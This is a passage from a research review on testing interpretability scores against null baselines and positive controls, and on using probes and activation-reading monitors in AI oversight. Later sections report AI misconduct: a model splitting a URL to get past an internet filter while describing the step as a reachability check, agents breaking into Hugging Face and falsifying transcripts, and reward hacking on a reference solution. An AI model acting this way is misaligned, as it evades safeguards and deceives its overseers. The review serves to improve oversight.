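For circuits, the natural comparison is with other parts of the same network. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) tested six circuits. Two came from transformers compiled from short programs, so the correct circuit was known. Researchers had found the other four in trained language models. These circuits continue a repeated sequence (induction), name the next variable in Python documentation (docstring), work out who receives an object, and choose an end year later than a start year (greater-than).

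One of their tests draws 100 random circuits and checks whether the proposed circuit reproduces the model's behaviour better than at least 90% of such circuits would. The proposed circuit must beat at least 96 of the 100 to establish this at the 0.05 level. Drawing larger random circuits makes the test harder. The object and greater-than circuits still beat random circuits with 90% as many connections as the whole model, and the induction and docstring circuits beat random circuits with 30% as many. Very large random circuits often contain the whole proposed circuit, so failing to beat them doesn't count against it.

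Another test compares the damage from removing the proposed circuit with the damage from removing a random circuit of the same size. For all four circuits from trained models, removing the circuit did more damage than removing random circuits drawn from the rest of the network. When the random circuits came from the whole network, removing the docstring circuit no longer did clearly more damage than removing a random one.

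Shi and colleagues also ran three stricter tests, whose null hypothesis is that the circuit is ideal. An ideal circuit performs as well as the full model, contains everything in the model that is relevant to the task, and has no unnecessary connections. To judge whether a connection is unnecessary, they added random paths to the circuit and measured how little changed when they removed a connection from one of them.

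Both compiled circuits passed all three tests. The induction circuit passed two, the docstring circuit passed one, and the other two circuits failed all three. About half of the greater-than circuit's connections were unnecessary, although the circuit had easily beaten random circuits. A circuit passes these tests when they detect no fault, so a small sample makes passing easier. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests for performance and leftover information miss a real fault.

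Any fault in the measure of faithfulness, which is how closely a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, also affects comparisons with random circuits. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of circuits from four automatic search methods. In 13.2% to 24.4% of the pairs, depending on the method, a standard faithfulness score ranked the circuit that reproduced the model's behaviour less well above the other. They attribute part of this to testing a circuit by replacing activations elsewhere in the network, which changes the signals the circuit works with. When they restored selected signals from the intact model in 100 persistent cases, the ranking became correct in 96.

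### Faults that random weights do not reveal

Neither checking whether new weights change the score nor running the Monte Carlo test reveals TCAV's collapse to 0 or 1 before a linear output layer. If the real score for zebras is 1, about 10 of 20 null models would also score 1, so p would be about 11/21 = 0.52, which looks like a weak result about zebras. If the researcher replaces the 0 or 1 with the cosine between the class weights and the concept vector, a trained network could score higher than all 20 null models and give p = 0.048, even though the zebra photographs still would not affect the score.

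If the researcher replaces the zebra photographs with 20 sets of random noise, all 20 null values equal the real score and p = 21/21 = 1, which exposes the fault. The derivation by Aslam and colleagues leads to the same conclusion without any computation and identifies the layers where the collapse must occur.

Comparing an explanation with randomly weighted networks also can't show whether it is the only one that fits. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example in which two units, A and B, both copy an input X, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. A circuit containing only A or only B reproduces the output. Each would beat almost any random network, and they are the same size, so choosing the smaller one doesn't help. To tell them apart, the researcher has to intervene on the units. If X is 0 and the researcher sets A to 1, the model outputs 1, but the circuit containing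 only B still predicts 0. Only the circuit with both units predicts the output correctly under every such intervention.

### Nulls that are too weak or too strong

*What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (Kendiukhov, 2026) shows how much a result's significance can depend on the null model. An AI system proposed and tested 141 hypotheses, mostly about scGPT, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells. One hypothesis was that scGPT's gene vectors form loops, which might reflect feedback between genes. Against a null that shuffled the vectors' entries between genes, the loops were significant in 11 of 12 layers for lung tissue and in all 12 for two other datasets. A stricter null linked each gene to its nearest neighbours and then rewired the links at random, preserving the number of links per gene. Against this null, none of 24 tests was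 significant.

About 27 of the hypotheses beat the main null chosen for them. Fewer than 15 beat the strictest standard, which is the highest threshold set by any kind of null. A large effect did not guarantee a pass. One set of features improved the detection of regulatory gene pairs by 0.112 AUROC but beat its null in only one of six comparisons, while another improved it by just 0.026 and beat its null in all six.

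The shuffled null is weak because it destroys nearly all structure, including simple correlations between genes. Random rewiring is the strictest null but not necessarily the right one, because it breaks up clusters and can create many long loops, which may make it hard to exceed for reasons unrelated to biology. None of the main kinds of null used scGPT with random weights. Because the loops are absent from the shuffled vectors, Kendiukhov infers that the model creates them, but an untrained scGPT might create them too.

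The same issue arises for directions that researchers fit to activations. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) uses two nulls to test whether a fitted direction carries a cue about which answer option to choose. The first is a random direction with the same covariance as the activations, which shows whether any typical direction would affect the output. The second is a direction found by shuffling the option labels and repeating the whole fitting procedure, which shows whether fitting alone could produce the effect. The shuffled labels gave the stricter test, much as an invented concept tests a concept vector more strictly than a random direction does.

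A null model can also preserve the property the researcher wants to detect. A linear probe can undo any rotation, so it does equally well on the original activations and on 20 rotated copies. The p-value is then 1, however much the layer has learned. Using an earlier checkpoint as the null model has the same problem if the network had already learned the property by then.

### Replacing simulation with a formula

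A derived baseline is better than simulation when its assumptions are realistic, especially if there are many tests. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) looks for units that respond to a single concept. For each unit and concept, it computes how surprising their association is, on a logarithmic scale. The unit's selectivity for a concept is that concept's share of the unit's total surprise. If no unit prefers any concept, selectivity follows a known distribution, Beta(1, C − 1), where C is the number of concepts. The chance of a selectivity of at least s is then

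(1 − s)^(C − 1)

With 50 concepts, a selectivity of 0.25 has a probability of 0.75⁴⁹, or about 0.00000075. A search over 1,000 units and 50 concepts makes 50,000 tests, so the corrected p-value is 50,000 times larger, or about 0.04. A selectivity of 0.2 would not be significant after the same correction. A researcher would need about a million null models to reach such small probabilities by simulation.

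The formula assumes that a unit's associations with different concepts are independent. But concepts such as "dog" and "animal" overlap, so a unit that responds to one will usually respond to the other. A modest number of simulations with the real concepts can show whether the formula is still a good approximation. If it isn't, the simulated baseline is safer.

### Planted answers as a positive control

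Researchers also need a positive control, a system built to contain a known answer, because a null model can't show whether a score would detect something that is there. Shi and colleagues used the compiled circuits as their positive control, so if those circuits had failed the tests, the tests would have been at fault.

Chanin used both kinds of control in an audit of SAE scores. The artificial activations came from known features, so Chanin could build a perfect SAE by hand. Chanin also made three damaged versions of a trained SAE. Two had random weights, and one of these had its threshold adjusted to keep the usual number of features active. The third had its decoder directions shuffled. A sound score should rank the perfect SAE at the top and the damaged ones near the bottom. Some questions concerned rare features that the SAEs were too small to hold, so a score that rewarded an SAE for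 answering them would be suspect. Korznikov and colleagues had earlier used planted features to show that an SAE can reconstruct activations well even when it recovers the features poorly.

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, trained 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B to make yes-or-no decisions using hidden decision trees. Each case had ten fields, such as a risk estimate or whether logging was on, and each tree used one to four of them. They then gave another language model ten of a copy's decisions and the output of one interpretability tool, and had it guess the copy's decision rule. The score was how well the guessed rule predicted new decisions.

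Asking for an explanation worked at least as well as any tool for the copies that explained their decisions honestly. When the copies gave no explanation or a false one, gradient-based scores raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points, and RelP helped most. SAEs, circuit tracing and the logit lens, which applies the output layer to earlier activations, gave no reliable benefit.

Zhong and colleagues also analysed what made each tool's scores vary. The gradient scores varied with whether a field affected the decision. The other tools' outputs depended mainly on the particular field and its value. Such outputs could differ greatly between trained and random networks, and so pass a test against random weights, yet reveal little about the planted rule.

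Planted rules are simpler than most of what a language model learns, and fine-tuning may store them in an unusual way. The SAEs were also trained on Gemma's activations before anyone planted the rules, which may have put them at a disadvantage. Zhong and colleagues consider the setting favourable overall, and expect tools that do poorly on a short checklist to do worse on real hidden objectives.

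## What to require before such scores inform oversight decisions

Developers already use evidence from inside language models to decide how to train them, whether to release them and how to explain their misbehaviour. In at least one release assessment, the developer compared this evidence with a baseline. Reviewers can ask for the same comparison in other cases. Six pieces of information are usually enough to judge whether a score supports a decision.

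### Where developers use internal evidence

The usual way to monitor a language model is to read its answers and written reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains why Anthropic no longer wants to depend on this alone. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic now runs some monitors that translate activations into text, but its interpretability team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

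Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model, describes such monitoring during training. Researchers trained probes to detect dishonesty, emotions, awareness of being tested, and reward hacking (getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend). They ran the probes on every transcript during most of post-training, the stage that turns a model into an assistant. A Claude model sorted the transcripts with the highest scores, and staff read the most worrying ones. They sometimes fixed training problems found this way but never used the probe scores as a direct training signal.

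Another tool, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), turns activations into short descriptions. In one test, Mythos 5 was instructed not to access the internet directly, but it split a web address into fragments to get past a filter. In its written reasoning, it described this as a check of whether the network was reachable. The NLA's output for those fragments mentioned a trick to bypass the filter. Anthropic warns that NLAs can hallucinate, and that a description on its own shows only that the model associates its situation with a concept, not that it is acting on it. In this case the command itself, which anyone can read, supports the description.

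*AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June* describes an earlier audit that included a baseline. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, auditors used NLAs to look for evaluation awareness, meaning internal signs that a model treats a situation as a test. The detection rate exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, including seven where the model never mentioned being tested, compared with 4% on control transcripts from deployment. This null baseline uses the same trained model on different inputs, so it measures how often the tool falsely detects a test.

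It also shows that a rate only slightly above 5% would mean little, because the auditors would need about 3,300 transcripts of each kind to distinguish 5% from 4% at the usual significance level. Two interventions gave better evidence. The measured rate shifted as predicted when researchers steered the model's activations and when they edited the evaluations to change how realistic they seemed.

Anthropic made a stronger claim with a score it reported for Claude Mythos 5.2. An AI investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from a behavioural audit, and a judge model rated it from 1 to 10. A rating of 6 or more means the internal readings connect the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts reached this level, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5.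 Cheema objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes behaviour.

To interpret the 43%, a reader needs to know how often the same procedure rates ordinary transcripts 6 or higher. Because the rating is about cause and effect, the natural check is to suppress the representation and see whether the choice changes. Anthropic ran such experiments on Mythos 5.

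Evidence from a model's internals can also affect when a company makes the model available to its own staff. *Section 4a*, an outside summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a 24-hour review that involved interpretability staff and took place before the model was used in agentic tools.

Some investigators have no evidence from inside the model. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research could not query the main model involved. They relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts, as Henry (2026) notes in *Unread, Not Unreadable*. METR found that the agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

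Article 86 of the EU's AI Act provides for a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role in certain high-risk decisions, such as those about jobs or credit, but it does not prescribe an interpretability method or a null baseline. O'Keefe and Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, argue more broadly that advances in AI capabilities must not reduce scrutability. The AI Security Institute acknowledges in its *Technical primer* (2026) that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood, so regulators have little settled practice to draw on.

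### A concept score of 1.00

Suppose a hospital reviewer must decide whether to approve a classifier that detects melanoma in photographs of skin. Doctors sometimes mark suspicious moles with a surgical pen, so the classifier might learn to treat ink as a sign of cancer. The developer reports a TCAV score of 1.00 for "ink marking", measured at the pooling layer of a ResNet-50. This sounds as if ink influences the result for every patient with melanoma.

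A linear output layer comes next, so the score had to be 0 or 1. The reviewer can conclude that moving any image's activations along the concept vector would raise the melanoma logit, which is a good reason to investigate. The score doesn't support any of these further conclusions:

- The effect is large. A tiny increase in the logit would also give 1.00.
- Ink affected a particular patient's result. The score does not depend on the patients' photographs.
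- A score of 1.00 is unusual. About half of all random directions would get it.
- The vector stands for ink. If most of the photographs with ink show melanomas and most of the others show harmless moles, the vector partly separates melanomas from moles. The score could then be 1.00 for a classifier that ignores ink.

The developer can avoid confusing ink with melanoma by choosing marked and unmarked photographs with the same mix of diagnoses. But the reviewer mainly needs to know whether ink changes the classifier's diagnoses, which an experiment can test directly. The developer takes 400 photographs of harmless moles without ink, digitally adds a pen line to each, and counts how many the classifier flags as melanoma. Because any edit might disturb the classifier, the developer also makes a control set with a line of the same size in a colour close to the skin's.

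Suppose the classifier flags 40 of the 400 original photographs, 44 with the control line and 72 with ink. Ink then adds 28 flags beyond the control line, or 7 percentage points. If the classifier flags 30 photographs only with ink and 2 only with the control line, the standard error is about 1.4 points, so the effect is clear. The reviewer could withhold approval until the developer retrains the classifier or finds a way to keep ink out of the photographs.

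If the classifier had flagged 45 photographs with ink, the effect would be a quarter of a point, and ink would be no reason to withhold approval. The concept score could be 1.00 in both cases.

A result near zero is reassuring only if the experiment could have detected a real problem. To check this, the developer can train another classifier on photographs in which every melanoma has ink and no harmless mole does. The same edit should then have a large effect. If it doesn't, the digital lines probably don't look enough like real ink.

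### A minimum report

The table sets out what a developer could report whenever a score is meant to support a decision.

| Item | What to state | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture and layer | The network, the layer, and every step between that layer and the output | ResNet-50, pooling layer, then a linear output layer |
| Known reductions | Any simpler quantity that the score equals | The sign of w · v, so the concept score can only be 0 or 1 |
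| Null baseline | The expected result without the property, how much it varies, and which null model or control gave it | 44 of 400 moles flagged with the control line |
| Effect above the baseline | The difference, in units that matter for the decision, and its uncertainty | 7 percentage points more moles flagged, with a standard error of 1.4 |
| Positive control | Whether the method detects an effect that someone planted | A large effect in a classifier trained to rely on ink |
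| Scope | The exact claim, the inputs it covers and what nobody has tested | Pen lines on harmless moles; no test of other marks or cameras |

Stating the architecture and the known reductions takes little effort and can make further analysis of the score unnecessary. In the example, they show that the concept score cannot settle the question, so the developer can skip the null baseline and go straight to the experiment with edited photographs.

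*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers state which behaviour and inputs they are explaining, how much error remains even in the best explanation of the chosen kind, how uncertain the result is, and which null models they used. They should also say whether the claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic. If several explanations fit equally well, they should report all of them.

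The six-item report doesn't require a search for rival explanations. A reviewer should add that requirement when the claim is about which mechanism a network uses, because incompatible mechanisms can fit the same evidence. The hospital's reviewer doesn't need it, because the decision depends on whether ink changes the result, not on how it does so.

Sarpong and Commey offer a ten-item checklist as a proposal, not an agreed standard. Under it, authors should cite known reductions and state the network's architecture and the exact output they are explaining. Their evidence must include at least one randomisation check, using either random weights or shuffled labels, and measures of faithfulness and stability.

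This would not reliably catch the fault in the example, because the checklist doesn't cover concept scores and a randomisation check can miss TCAV's collapse. The two sample reports also show how much detail authors might leave out. One gives the result of the check as a cosine similarity below 0.1 with the scores from random weights. The other records only that the method passed, so a reviewer can't determine the baseline or the size of the difference.

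Sarpong and Commey's survey describes a positive control in which researchers plant a known shortcut, such as a particular word, in a text classifier's training data. They confirm that the classifier uses the word, then check whether an attribution method ranks it near the top. Their checklist doesn't include this test, although passing it is probably the most direct evidence that a method can find what a reviewer is worried about.

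Heap and colleagues make a narrower recommendation for SAEs. They argue for routine comparisons with random models and for measures of how abstract the features are.

In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) start from the people who use explanations. They want researchers to settle what an explanation is for, which properties it needs and what action it should support before inventing more methods. They had a language model classify 617 conference papers on explainability from 2023 and 2024. It labelled 77% as proposing a new method and 11% as formally defining what an explanation should achieve. In a small check, they agreed with 88% of its answers.

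They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners. Thirteen had relied on sanity checks, and eight had either assumed that an explanation was faithful to the model or not evaluated whether it was. Fifteen said that one difficulty was not knowing how to check an explanation's quality. The sample is small, but it suggests that many people who receive these scores would not know to ask for a baseline.

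### Leads that someone can check

Requiring a full report for every observation would slow research down. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to generate hypotheses. Moshkovitz and colleagues likewise criticize methods that promise to help users, not research that tries to understand networks for its own sake.

The exemption makes sense when someone can check a lead by other means. During Anthropic's monitoring, a probe for "feeling bored" flagged a transcript in which a coding agent had exploited a reference solution in the project's history. The probe's label gave little indication of the problem, but the transcript showed what the agent had done. Similarly, researchers used NLAs to trace Opus 4.6's unprompted replies in Russian to malformed training data, which people can inspect directly. A null baseline would have added little in either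 case.

If a developer's probes flag no misconduct, a reviewer has nothing further to inspect. When the developer offers this result as evidence that a model is safe, the reviewer needs to know how often the same probes detect planted misconduct.

### Monitors with known error rates

A monitor can be useful even if nobody understands it. If a probe catches 90% of the misconduct in held-out transcripts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, those error rates are what matter for choosing which transcripts to review. Google DeepMind's interpretability team takes a related position in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), describing a move away from ambitious reverse-engineering and toward measuring progress by empirical feedback.

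Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that deep learning could advance without much theory because predictive performance gave a clear signal of progress, and that explanations lack such a signal. A monitor with measured error rates has one, which is a reason to take those measurements seriously. Comparing the monitor with random networks is therefore optional for the claim that it detects misconduct.

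At these error rates, if 100 of a million transcripts contain misconduct, the monitor would flag 90 of them and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 flags would be correct. That may be good enough for deciding what staff should read, but a flag alone would not be enough to conclude that a particular transcript contains misconduct.

The held-out cases must also resemble those the monitor will be used on. Confirmed examples of a model hiding its aims are hard to collect, so researchers often have to create them deliberately. On one auditing benchmark, agents using NLAs, without access to the training data, identified why a deliberately altered model catered to the biases of the system that scored it. This is a useful positive control, although problems that arise by accident may be harder to recognise.

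A monitor that reads activations should also be compared with one that reads only text. The main reason to read activations is that some of the model's reasoning may not appear in its output. If the text-only monitor catches the same cases with no more false alarms, the activations add nothing on those cases.

Low error rates do not support claims about what a model knew. In the June system card's summary, Anthropic concludes from its interpretability analyses that Mythos 5 is aware that some of its reckless or destructive actions are transgressive. This claim needs its own control, because an NLA might infer a violation from the general situation. Researchers could give the NLA activations from similar transcripts in which the rules permitted the same command, and count how often it still describes a violation.

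### Gaming, compute and access

Developers can satisfy a checklist's wording without improving their evidence, for example by picking a weak null model or a positive control so obvious that any method would pass. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* concedes that its framework cannot stop researchers from defining the task so that their favourite explanation wins. The paper asks them to disclose the choice so that readers can treat it as an assumption.

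Reviewers can make gaming harder by choosing the planted cases themselves and keeping them secret until the developer has fixed the method. They can also agree in advance on what counts as failure, as Rahman and colleagues did when they set limits before their melanoma audit. Both precautions require a reviewer who understands the score, and the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues suggests such reviewers may be hard to find.

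Running 20 random copies of a frontier model on every transcript would take about 20 times as much compute as running the trained model on them once, but a sample is enough for most purposes. With 1,000 transcripts, the baseline takes 20,000 runs, or 2% of the compute needed to process a million transcripts once. The copies can't generate sensible text, but they only have to process text that the trained model has already written.

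Other checks take less compute. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that researchers can estimate uncertainty by resampling stored activations. A comparison with ordinary transcripts, like the one for Opus 4.6, uses the trained model as it is.

Access may limit baseline testing more than compute does. An outside reviewer can't randomise weights that a developer won't share. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI told METR that even OpenAI's own researchers could not query the main model. If nobody can measure a baseline, investigators can still use a score to choose which transcripts to read first, but a developer should not cite it as evidence that a model is safe to release.
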